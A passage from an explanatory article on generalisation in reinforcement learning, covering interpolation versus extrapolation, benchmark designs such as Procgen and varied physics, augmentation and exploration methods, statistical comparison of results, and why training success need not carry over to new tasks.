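| 0.5, 1 | Interpolation | 0.5, 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation | 0.25, 0.5 | Extrapolation |
| 0.2, 0.5 | Extrapolation | 0.1, 0.5 | Extrapolation |
| 1.25, 0.8 | Extrapolation | 1, 0.8 | Combinatorial interpolation |

Two of the four verdicts change, in opposite directions, although the physics and the policy are the same throughout.

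Physics sometimes gives a good reason to prefer one description over another. Buckingham's Π theorem implies that a system with d variables and p fundamental dimensions, such as length, mass and time, can be described equivalently by d − p dimensionless numbers. *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 3 centimetres in the training data and one with short sides of 5 and 3 kilometres in the test data. The second triangle is an enormous extrapolation when described by its side lengths in centimetres, but not when described by the ratio of those sides, which is 3/5 for both triangles.

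The same reasoning applies to policies. *Dimensionless Policies based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (2023) proves that a solution to a control problem transfers exactly to any context with the same dimensionless numbers, once its inputs and outputs have been rescaled. For example, when a motor with maximum torque τ has to swing up a pendulum of mass m and length l under gravity g, the difficulty depends on τ/(mgl), ignoring air resistance and friction. Doubling both the pendulum's length and the motor's maximum torque leaves this ratio unchanged. The old policy will work on the new pendulum if every torque is doubled and everything takes √2 times as long.

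*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) applies such scaling to already trained policies, including in a transfer from simulation to a physical pendulum. Scaled policies worked over a larger region of contexts than unscaled ones, even when the dimensionless numbers matched only roughly. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also cites earlier work in which models trained on dimensionless variables made good predictions outside their training support. The benefit depends on the policy using the rescaled quantities, so replotting the contexts in dimensionless variables does not help a policy that still receives raw measurements.

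Angles raise a similar problem. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) creates out-of-distribution tests by training simulated robots on the lower part of a range and testing them on the rest. This is extrapolation for target speeds, which range from 0.1 to 3.0. But the paper splits target directions, which range from 0 to 2π, in the same way. Directions wrap around, so a target of 359° is only one degree from a target of 0°, even though it is at the opposite end of the range.

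The values of an unordered factor have no others between them, so its convex hull contains only the values that occurred in training. If a game has colour schemes numbered 1, 2 and 3, scheme 2 is not between the others, because the numbering is arbitrary. Any new scheme is therefore extrapolation, while a familiar scheme on a familiar type of level can be combinatorial interpolation if the two were never paired in training. If the researcher instead records the amounts of red, green and blue in the background, purple does lie between red and blue, so whether a purple background counts as interpolation again depends on how the researcher describes the factor.

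### Which tests should be harder?

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor, such as friction, to be the easiest of these tests, followed by new combinations involving familiar unordered values, then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They expect unordered values that never appeared in training to be the hardest. A test also becomes harder as more factors take unfamiliar values or combinations, and easier if training included more contexts or a wider range of the relevant factor. Extra training steps help only up to a point, because they add little variety.

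The ranking is only partial, so it doesn't determine whether one new colour scheme is harder than three parameters that are each slightly out of range. Answering that would take a numerical distance between tasks. The ranking is also based more on argument than on measurement. Kirk and colleagues reason that nothing in ordinary training makes a policy respond correctly to values that were absent from training, so success will usually need prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation during the episode. That is a good reason not to rely on extrapolation, but it doesn't mean the policy will fail. For example, a new background colour belongs to the hardest category, but it does no harm to a policy whose actions don't depend on the background.

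### Fixed, random and extreme parameters

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) sets up a standard experiment for distinguishing interpolation from extrapolation. It uses three versions of each of six simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The deterministic version, D, keeps every parameter at its default. The random version, R, draws each parameter from an interval around the default at the start of every episode. The extreme version, E, draws each parameter from two intervals, one on either side of R's. The table shows the values for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

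| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Packer and colleagues trained a policy on each version and tested each policy on all three, which gave nine success rates. They used the rate for training and testing on D as a baseline, and called the rate for training and testing on R "interpolation". Their "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of the rates for D to R, D to E and R to E, where the first letter is the training version. R is therefore in-distribution for the policy trained on R but out-of-distribution for the one trained on D.

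Averaged over the six problems, PPO policies succeeded in 78% of baseline episodes and scored 71% on interpolation and 48% on extrapolation. Extrapolation was therefore harder overall, as expected, but the size of the drop varied widely. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 86% on the baseline, 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. On the pole-balancing problem, another standard algorithm, A2C, scored 100% on interpolation and 94% on extrapolation.

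These numbers depend partly on the design of the scheme. Packer and colleagues set the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E, which affects the size of the drop. Every parameter in E is also extreme at once. For HalfCheetah, R and E each fill one eighth of the full box of parameter values, and the other three quarters, where only one or two parameters are extreme, go untested. We therefore can't tell from a failure in E whether low friction alone would have caused it. The extrapolation score is also a geometric mean of three success rates, so it is zero if any one of them is zero, however good the other two are.

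Packer and colleagues picked settings such as the learning rate by testing on the same version used for training. This makes the extrapolation scores more credible, because they didn't tune a policy trained on R to do well in E. Researchers have continued to reserve regions of parameter space for testing, as in the 2025 racing experiment.

### Small problems in training, large ones in testing

Another way to test extrapolation is to make the problems bigger. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained policies to rearrange blocks into a required tower, using problems with 4 to 7 blocks. The policies then solved all 23 test problems, which had 8 to 17 blocks. When the goal could consist of several towers, they solved all 26 test problems, which had up to 20 blocks. Even if the 23 single-tower problems were drawn at random, solving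 all of them is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% at the 95% confidence level.

Larger problems have more available actions, which an ordinary network with a fixed list of outputs can't handle. They also fall outside Kirk and colleagues' definition, which requires all contexts to share one set of actions. Ståhlberg and colleagues avoided the need for a fixed list by having the policy choose among possible next states instead of named actions. Their graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each object and updates it using the facts that involve that object, such as which block is on top of which. It applies the same weights to every block, so it can run on 5 blocks or 20.

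Size still mattered with this design. In another task, an agent collects rewards on a grid. The network has 30 layers and can't compute distances greater than 30, so on large grids the agent may be unable to head for the nearest reward.

In Spanner, the agent walks down a corridor, picks up spanners on the way and uses them to tighten nuts at the end. Training problems had at most 4 nuts and 6 spanners, while test problems had up to 12 nuts and 24 spanners. The standard version of the method solved 18 of 22 test problems and failed on some with more nuts or spanners than in training. When Ståhlberg and colleagues calculated the value of each training state exactly, instead of estimating it with a network, the resulting policy solved all 22. They concluded that the original training had probably sampled too few dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The apparent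 limit on problem size came partly from which states the training covered.

### Unfamiliar states in a familiar game

A policy acts on states, so a description of its training instances only indirectly shows what it has experienced. The on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states introduced earlier come from Witty and colleagues' *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper calls good performance in off-policy states interpolation and good performance in unreachable states extrapolation. Both terms are therefore defined by how an agent could reach a state rather than by ranges of parameters.

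A small grid world in the paper shows why the difference between off-policy and unreachable states matters. The agent starts at a fixed square on the left and moves one column to the right at every step, so it can never reach the upper-left corner. With enough exploration, an agent that only stores a table could learn the best action for every square it can reach. It would then perform perfectly in off-policy states without generalising at all. Only a test in an unreachable square, such as that corner, would reveal its failure to generalise.

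Witty and colleagues ran their main experiment on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, scoring the first time they visit each segment, while five enemies patrol. They built an adjustable copy of the game and trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the future return of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. They created off-policy states by having people or other agents play part of the game, or by taking a burst of random actions, before the trained agent took over. They created unreachable states by altering the start of the game, which involved moving the player, shifting or removing enemies, adding a segment, or marking one to four segments as already visited.

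Marking a single segment as visited could cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, even though it left less of the level to complete. After this change, or when started from a new position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing a segment. The networks consistently overestimated how much reward the agent would collect from off-policy and unreachable states.

An altered game might be harder, so Witty and colleagues trained further agents on each alteration. These reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward with visited segments and 90% with new starting positions, so the original agent failed there because it generalised poorly. With enemies removed, even agents trained on that alteration reached only 14%, so low scores in that condition are hard to interpret. Taking 50 random actions at the start of each training episode nearly doubled the reward from human-made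 starting points and from the altered games. Later work on exploration has followed up on this result.

### Reachable and unreachable generalisation

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, extended reachability from one environment to a set of training instances. They consider instances that differ only in their starting state, which includes the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions from at least one training starting state has a non-zero probability of leading to it. Reachable generalisation means testing from reachable starting states, and unreachable generalisation means testing from the others.

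Reachability is separate from the question of distribution, as mazes show.

| | Reachable in training | Unreachable in training |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | A training maze with a new starting square, picked at random as in training | A new maze from the same generator |
| Out-of-distribution | A training maze with the start always in a corner where no training episode began | A maze larger than any the generator makes |

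A reachable test starts in a state the agent could have reached during training, so every state that follows is also reachable. A policy that acts optimally in all reachable states is therefore guaranteed to be optimal in every reachable test, whether or not the test is in-distribution. This requires no generalisation in the usual sense, because a complete table of memorised actions would be enough. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) stresses that this guarantee does not extend to unreachable tests, where the policy has to act in states it could not have encountered in training, however much it explored.

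Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents from 40 starting states in a small grid of four rooms, then tested them from both reachable and unreachable states. One test set kept each training layout and goal but changed the agent's position and direction, so every start was reachable. The other also moved the doorways to create new layouts, so every start was unreachable. Agents that explored for longer during training did better on both test sets, but no better on the training starts.

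### How an in-distribution instance leads to unfamiliar states

Let d(s | π, c) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s when the context is c. Across all contexts, the share is

d(s) = Σ_c p(c) · d(s | π, c).

An in-distribution test draws contexts from the same p(c) as training. The agent may still face states it never met in training, because training used only a sample of contexts and because d(s | π, c) depends on the policy. For example, a new maze from the same generator can contain junctions unlike any in the training mazes. In Keshari's 2026 experiment, the Heist agents that did no better than random play on new levels were tested on in-distribution instances.

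Familiar instances carry a similar risk, because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. Suppose a policy has a 0.5% chance at each step of entering a state unlike any it encountered in training. If these chances are independent, the probability of this happening at least once in 200 steps is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The policy may then take a poor action and move even further from the states it encountered in training.

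Successful training can make this worse, because as a policy improves, it spends more time on a few good routes and gets less training elsewhere. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a cross-shaped grid. The goal is at the centre, and each of four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the correct action, so a policy can succeed by learning "on this colour, go down". Elsewhere on the grid, other actions are correct for the same colour.

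A PPO agent reached nearly optimal training returns but did not reliably handle new background colours. Explore-Go's only change is to begin each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, up to eight in this grid, and train PPO only on the steps that follow. The agent then practises from many more positions, where colour does not help it choose an action. It learned more slowly but reached similar training returns and did significantly better on new colours, even though the test states were unreachable during training.

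The method did not clearly carry over to Procgen, where Weltevrede and colleagues treat all test levels as unreachable. With up to 200 exploratory steps per episode, test returns appeared better in three games, slightly worse in two and no different in the other eleven. The exploratory steps use up part of the training budget, and Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent often failed to find usefully different states. In the three games where returns seemed to improve, other objects move by themselves, so the state changes even when the player hardly moves.

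## Why do findings differ from one kind of task to another?

Explore-Go's extra exploration helped in a small grid but made no clear difference in most Procgen games. Such uneven results are common in research on generalisation. Some methods double the test return in one game and leave it unchanged in another. This is partly because the games differ and partly because of chance and the settings of each experiment.

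### Different games favour different augmentations

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images so that it learns to ignore the alteration. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight alterations on each of the 16 Procgen games, training on 200 levels per game. One of them, random crop, shifts the picture slightly. Colour jitter changes the colours at random, and random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes both colours and textures. Their method, DrAC, subtracts two penalties from PPO's usual objective:

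J_DrAC = J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V).

G_π measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the original image and the altered copy. G_V is the squared difference between the network's estimates of future return for the two images. The constant α, here 0.1, sets the weight of the penalties. The best alteration varied from game to game.

| Best augmentation | Games |
|---|---|
| Random crop | Bigfish, Chaser, Dodgeball, Fruitbot, Heist, Leaper, Maze, Plunder, Starpilot |
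| Colour jitter | Climber, Miner, Ninja |
| Random convolution | CoinRun, Jumper |
| Flip | Bossfight |
| Rotation | Caveflyer |

The best augmentation for a game is hard to guess from its appearance. Raileanu and colleagues point out that Ninja resembles Jumper but shares its best augmentation with Miner, which looks quite different. However, the choice made little difference on average. With PPO's test return in each game set to 100%, DrAC averaged 138% with the best augmentation for each game and 133% with random crop in every game. The researchers also identified the best augmentations from test scores, so a few may have ranked first by chance.

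Another version, UCB-DrAC, chooses an augmentation before each update, favouring those that recently led to high training returns and those it has rarely tried. Its test return averaged 140% of PPO's, but ranged from equal to PPO's to more than double it.

| Game | PPO, test | UCB-DrAC, test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 4.0 | 9.7 | +143% |
| Plunder | 5.0 | 8.9 | +78% |
| Chaser | 5.0 | 6.7 | +34% |
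| Miner | 8.5 | 9.7 | +14% |
| Caveflyer | 5.1 | 5.3 | +4% |
| CoinRun | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0% |

This spread arises partly because some games leave more room for improvement than others. PPO already scored 8.5 out of 10 in CoinRun, so no method could have raised that score by more than 18%. Researchers have since raised Procgen scores in other ways. Trumpp and colleagues, for example, used a new network and sharper images in their 2026 experiments.

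Newer methods also show large differences between games. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents for seven Procgen games using only recordings of play. They first trained a model to generate game frames, then trained the agent inside that model, starting most often from the points where it had most to learn. On new levels, their method beat the best of six other methods by 17% in CoinRun and 47% in Jumper. The ranking of the other six depended even more on the game. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings, scored 5.12 in CoinRun, close to the 5.31 for copying the recorded actions, but only 0.32 in Miner, where copying scored 4.68.

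### Plain and specialised algorithms

Packer and colleagues also used their fixed, random and extreme versions of six control problems, described in the previous section, to compare algorithms. They took two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, and combined each with two schemes designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt repeatedly runs 100 episodes with varied physics and, after an initial phase, trains only on the ten with the lowest returns. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same instance, so that it can infer the physics from the first. The table shows percentage success rates, averaged over the six problems and five runs.

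| Algorithm | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 30 | 21 |

Of the four specialised combinations Packer and colleagues tested, only EPOpt with PPO was an exception to their conclusion that plain algorithms generalise better than specialised ones. It beat plain PPO on both measures and had the best interpolation score of all. Its advantage came from Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, where actions are continuous forces. On Hopper it nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score of 40%. It did worse than PPO on the other three problems, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. Packer and colleagues suspect that continuous actions are important for EPOpt, though six problems are too few to rule out other explanations.

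The lowest scores in the table are weak evidence about generalisation. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2% of episodes even when training and testing both used the default physics, so it had not learned the tasks. RL² was also hard to train, but when combined with A2C on Pendulum it scored almost 100% on interpolation and 82% on extrapolation.

### Reward shaping and drone racing

Two studies from 2026 test specialised methods on task families that vary in different ways. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) varies the physics of four simulated control tasks by multiplying two parameters, such as torso mass and floor friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. The agent trains only with the default physics, but an evolutionary search adjusts its reward. Each round of the search trains a policy with each of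 60 altered reward functions, then scores the policies by the original reward in 25 other instances. The study compares this method with domain randomisation, which trains the agent directly on varied instances, here the same 25 plus the default. The table gives average returns on 100 new instances.

| Task | PPO, default physics only | Domain randomisation | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
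| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Reward shaping has the highest average in two tasks and domain randomisation in the other two, but this reversal is uncertain. Usaratniwart and colleagues ran each method only five times per task and found no significant differences after correcting for eight comparisons. Two groups of five runs can interleave in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value for their rank test is 2/252, or 0.0079. Their corrected threshold was 0.00625, so no difference could have been significant. Reward shaping reached the minimum p-value against plain PPO in InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where its worst run beat PPO's best. Its lead over domain randomisation in Hopper had a p-value of 0.016, while the differences in HalfCheetah and Ant were well within the variation between runs.

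The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the search trains thousands of policies and repeatedly keeps the one that does best in the 25 validation instances. That selection might help even with the original reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the search with the reward unchanged.

In drone racing, the layout of the track varies. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on many generated tracks at once, replacing a track when the policy's reward on it stopped changing. On 40 unseen tracks, the policy succeeded in 69.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% for an earlier method designed to generalise and 0% for policies trained on a single track. This reliability came with somewhat slower lap times on four tracks designed by people.

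| Track | General policy, seconds | Policy trained on that track, seconds | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 2.34 | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 | 4.70 | 9% |

Over the four tracks together, the general policy is 15% slower, but the slowdown is four times as large on Kidney as on SplitS.

These results fit Packer and colleagues' conclusion better than they first appear to. Green and colleagues score each method by dividing success by lap time and averaging over tracks. The earlier method scored 0.022, while ordinary PPO, trained in parallel on a fixed set of many tracks, scored about 0.10. Replacing tracks at the right moment raised that score by only about 10%, so much of the improvement came from training a standard algorithm on varied tracks.

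### What varies between instances

A method helps when its assumptions match what varies across a family of tasks. Augmentation assumes that some feature of the image is irrelevant, which suits families where appearance varies. Raileanu and colleagues tested this by replacing the background of a training level with one from another game and comparing the policy's action probabilities before and after. On a measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, the average difference was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

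Training an agent to ignore a feature does harm if the feature matters. If a red key opens only red doors, an agent trained to ignore colour will try the wrong ones. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, so the correct action may change too. Flipping was nevertheless the best augmentation in Bossfight, so an augmentation can work despite a plausible objection to it.

When layouts vary, the choice of training layouts matters more. Green and colleagues' generator draws a smooth closed curve and places gates along it, so there is always a flyable route. When they placed gates uniformly at random instead, the score fell from 0.165 to 0.081. Some of the curve-based generator's advantage comes from the test set, however, because it also produced 31 of the 40 test tracks. The difference might be smaller on a test set of only human-designed tracks.

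Changes in dynamics need another approach, because altering the colours in an image doesn't vary physical properties such as how slippery a floor is. Usaratniwart and colleagues argue that most augmentation, regularisation and network changes don't address new dynamics, so they adjust the reward instead. If the reward itself varies, the policy also needs some sign of which reward applies. In a game where the sky's colour shows whether the agent should collect or avoid the fruit, colour jitter would remove that sign. Kirk and colleagues describe variation in reward as underexplored and recommend building benchmarks for it.

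### How hard the reward is to find

Suppose an agent must pass through a corridor to reach a reward, where each junction has two exits and a wrong turn ends the episode. With ten junctions, an agent that chooses at random reaches the reward once in 1,024 episodes on average, or about 98 times in 100,000. With twenty, it succeeds about once in a million episodes, so it will probably never see the reward in 100,000. A method that makes the agent explore more systematically might be decisive in the second corridor even if it didn't help in the first. It would raise both training and test returns, even if the policy were no better at transferring what it had learned.

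*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 NeurIPS Procgen competition, which gave agents 8 million training steps per game. One entrant added a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which made training slightly faster but left performance about the same. The entrant noted that, unlike in the original design, the bonus did not carry over between episodes, and that this may have weakened it. Exploration is less of an obstacle in drone racing, where Green and colleagues reward the drone for every bit of progress towards the next gate. Usaratniwart and colleagues also use tasks with frequent rewards. They expect reward shaping to matter most where rewards are rare, but have not yet tested this.

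### Whether one policy can be best in every instance

Which training method does better can depend on the mix of conditions in the test tasks. For example, a robot might be unable to observe whether its floor is rough or icy. Walking fast earns a reward of 10 on a rough floor and 0 on ice, while walking slowly earns 6 on either. If 80% of training floors are rough, walking fast averages 8, so ordinary training favours it. A method that concentrates on the worst episodes, as EPOpt does, favours walking slowly. On test floors with the same proportions, walking slowly averages 2 points less than walking fast. If half the test floors are icy, it averages 1 point more, because the average for walking fast falls to 5.

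An agent that could identify the floor would earn 10 on rough floors and 6 on ice. RL² has a memory so that the agent can identify its environment in this way. This may explain the success on Pendulum, where the agent can learn the pendulum's length and mass from how it swings. Memory is less useful if the observation already contains what the agent needs. Green and colleagues' drone receives its velocity and the positions of the next two gates, and a version with a recurrent network scored 13% lower, mainly because it completed fewer tracks. In some Procgen games, by contrast, one frame doesn't show which way a projectile is moving, and several competition entrants gave their agents more than one frame.

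### Settings and random seeds

Results on the same games can also differ because researchers set up their algorithms differently. In the Procgen competition, the organisers' PPO baseline had an average normalised score of 0.20 on new levels after training on 200 levels. The team MSRL reached 0.53 with the same algorithm by enlarging the network, tuning the settings through a series of automated searches and adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights. The winning entry, which used a more complex algorithm related to PPO, scored 0.61. MSRL's improvement over the baseline was therefore about four times the winner's lead over MSRL.

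MSRL found no benefit from augmentation, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) or batch normalisation (rescaling its internal signals). In 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* had found that all three, along with L2 regularisation, improved generalisation in CoinRun. The winning team found that randomly shifting the image helped fairly consistently. Mohanty and colleagues report that the benefit of augmentation sometimes became insignificant once entrants had tuned the network and the algorithm. A technique may help an untuned agent by correcting a fault that better settings would have removed.

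A technique that helps at one strength can fail at another. In drone racing, Green and colleagues got their best results with an L2 penalty of 0.00001, while penalties at least ten times as large harmed performance or made training unstable. Another competition entrant greatly improved PPO by widening the network and averaging its final feature maps, as Impoola later did.

Variation between random seeds also makes findings harder to compare. In Usaratniwart and colleagues' HalfCheetah results, domain randomisation averaged a return of 4,956 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 1,759. The standard error of that average is about 790, so the 964-point lead over reward shaping could easily be due to chance. The competition scored each entry by the best of three trials, which favours methods whose results vary widely.

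### The no-free-lunch argument

Kirk and colleagues doubt that a better algorithm could remove these differences and generalise well on every kind of task. They draw an analogy with Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997), under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem.

The argument applies to unseen contexts. For example, an agent stands at a junction under a coloured sign, with a reward of 1 to the left or right. It trains with red, blue and green signs and is then tested with a yellow one.

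| Family | Red, blue and green signs | Yellow sign | Guess left | Guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward on the left | Reward on the left | 1 | 0 |
| B | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | 0 | 1 |

The two families are identical during training, so no algorithm can learn which one it is in. An agent that goes left under the yellow sign with probability q has an expected reward of q in family A and 1 − q in family B, which averages to ½ whatever q is. With n unseen colours, there are 2ⁿ families. For each colour, the reward is on the left in half the families and on the right in the other half, so every policy still averages ½ over all of them.

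This result depends on giving every family equal weight, but real families are not arbitrary. People write level generators with consistent rules, and the laws of physics don't change when a robot enters a new room. If family A is nine times as likely as family B, guessing left earns 0.9 on average and guessing right only 0.1. An algorithm that tends to continue the pattern from training would then do better.

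The argument is also compatible with a method gaining in one real family without losing in another, because its losses may all fall in families that nobody will ever encounter. UCB-DrAC's average test return was at least as high as PPO's in 15 of the 16 Procgen games, and PPO's published test score in the other, Dodgeball, is probably a misprint. The argument does rule out generalising to unseen contexts without any assumption about how they relate to the training contexts. Theorems about performance on new tasks therefore have to state such assumptions, as a later section explains.

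### One average or many results?

If different methods suit different families of tasks, a method's average score on a benchmark depends on which families the benchmark contains. The invented scores below are for a benchmark with twelve games in which appearance varies and four in which layout varies.

| Games | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve with varied appearance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Four with varied layout | 0.40 | 0.60 |
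| Average of all sixteen | 0.625 | 0.60 |

Method A has the higher average score, but method B does better when layouts vary. If eight games varied in appearance and eight in layout, A's average would fall to 0.55 and B's would be higher, with no change to either method. A has the higher average only if more than two thirds of the games vary in appearance.

A single game can also determine whether a method looks better or worse than PPO on average. Raileanu and colleagues tested IBAC-SNI, an older method that limits how much information about the image passes through the network. Its test return averaged 103% of PPO's over the 16 games, but the median was only 86%. In Heist it scored 9.8 on test levels against PPO's 2.4, and without that game its average would have been a little over 80%. The Heist score is itself doubtful, because the same agents scored only 4.8 on their training levels.

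There is still a good case for averages. Someone designing a general-purpose algorithm doesn't know which task it will be used on next, and its average performance over many games gives some indication of how well it will do. Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors in 16 games are independent and equally large, the average has a quarter of the standard error of a single game. Testing each game separately risks finding differences that aren't real. With a 5% significance threshold and 16 independent games, two equally good methods have a 56% chance of showing a statistically significant difference in at least one game.

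Mohanty and colleagues ranked entrants in their Procgen competition by mean normalised score because the games have similar difficulty and clear maximum scores, so a few games were unlikely to dominate the mean. They also included four games that entrants had never seen, which made it harder to win by tuning for particular games. Even so, the ranking depended on how many levels the agents could train on. The entrant who came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200.

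Combining two goals in one score raises a similar difficulty within a single family of tasks. Green and colleagues' measure gives 0.10 both to a policy that completes 80% of tracks in 8 seconds each and to one that completes 40% in 4 seconds each, although the second crashes or fails to finish three times as often. One crash at racing speed can destroy the drone, so an operator would need the success rate and the lap times separately.

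## Why does success in training not settle what a policy does next?

A classifier that labels every training photograph correctly can still mislabel new ones, and a neural-network policy can likewise succeed in training and fail on new tasks. Reinforcement learning adds further difficulties. A policy's actions determine which data it learns from and which states it has to handle later. A limited set of training instances also leaves uncertainty about how new instances work, and training may never reward the best way to act under that uncertainty. Finally, different goals can require the same actions on every training instance but different actions elsewhere.

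### The policy chooses its own data

In supervised learning, the examples are fixed before training starts, and the model's answer to one example has no effect on the next. A classifier with a 1% error rate therefore makes one mistake per hundred inputs on average. A policy's mistakes can lead to more mistakes, because they can take it into unfamiliar states. If a policy errs in 1% of familiar states but gets every action wrong after its first error, it takes about 37 wrong actions on average in a 100-step episode. This is a pessimistic assumption, since many environments let a policy recover.

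*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025) describes compounding errors as a well-studied problem in behavioural cloning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. A small mistake takes the policy to a state that the expert never visited, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. With suitable networks, cloning can now learn a single complex task from a modest number of demonstrations, but learning to handle variations between tasks still requires a lot of data.

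An agent that learns by trial and error has a partial remedy, because it visits the states its mistakes lead to and can learn from them. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) isolates this benefit by training two agents. The active agent learns in the usual way, by acting in the environment. The passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches of data in the same order, but acts only when tested. It generally performs much worse. If it overestimates the value of an action that the active agent rarely takes, the data contain few of the low rewards that would correct the estimate.

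Even an active agent learns mostly about the states it visits often, and its training return is little evidence of how well it acts in the others. In the grid of four rooms described earlier, Weltevrede and colleagues found that agents that explored for longer had no better training returns than the rest, but acted optimally in a larger share of all the states they could have reached.

A policy can also create misleading patterns in its own data. Suppose a sign at the start of a wide corridor shows whether the reward is at the left or right of the far end. An agent that always follows the left wall when the sign points left, and the right wall otherwise, doesn't need to remember the sign, because its position carries the same information as long as the two routes don't overlap. If someone moves the agent to the other wall halfway along, it will go to the wrong side.

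*Bad Habits* (2023) calls this effect policy confounding. The link between position and reward exists only because of how the agent behaves. Earlier studies had found agents relying similarly on timers, their own posture and their previous actions. According to *Breaking Habits* (2025), such shortcuts work only within the trajectories an agent typically follows. A policy that depends on one can therefore fail in a training maze after a single push.

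### The zookeeper

A policy that is optimal in every state of every training instance may still be a poor choice for new instances. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can look at a picture of a hand-drawn map that unambiguously shows where the otters are.

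With enough practice, the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly. Using the map then succeeds 100% of the time and peeking 95%, so reinforcement learning favours the map. In a new zoo, however, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better by peeking. More practice in the same zoos doesn't help, because using the map is the better strategy there. Training in more zoos would help if it raised the robot's accuracy on new maps above 95%.

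The new zoos in this example come from the same distribution as the training zoos. Nothing is hidden from the robot either, since the map gives the otters' exact location. But the robot does not know how to read every map. Uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, rather than chance, is usually called epistemic uncertainty.

### Guessing the same picture again

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times in all. The researchers trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. It either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended.

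Suppose a policy's first guess is correct for 90% of new pictures, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without the 20-guess limit, repeating a wrong guess for ever costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The average return is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0.

A policy that switches to a correct second guess pays only 1 on the pictures it first gets wrong, so its average return is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.

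Even choosing randomly among the ten labels after the first mistake would give about −0.53. If each policy had only one guess per picture, as in ordinary classification, all three would score 90%.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two such alternatives. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. Both matched the standard network's training performance and did better on new pictures. Training could not favour either of them, because a policy that gets every training picture right at the first attempt never needs a second guess. The standard network also could not correct a wrong guess. The picture is the entire state and a mistake does not change it, so a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state gives the same wrong label again.

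### The epistemic POMDP

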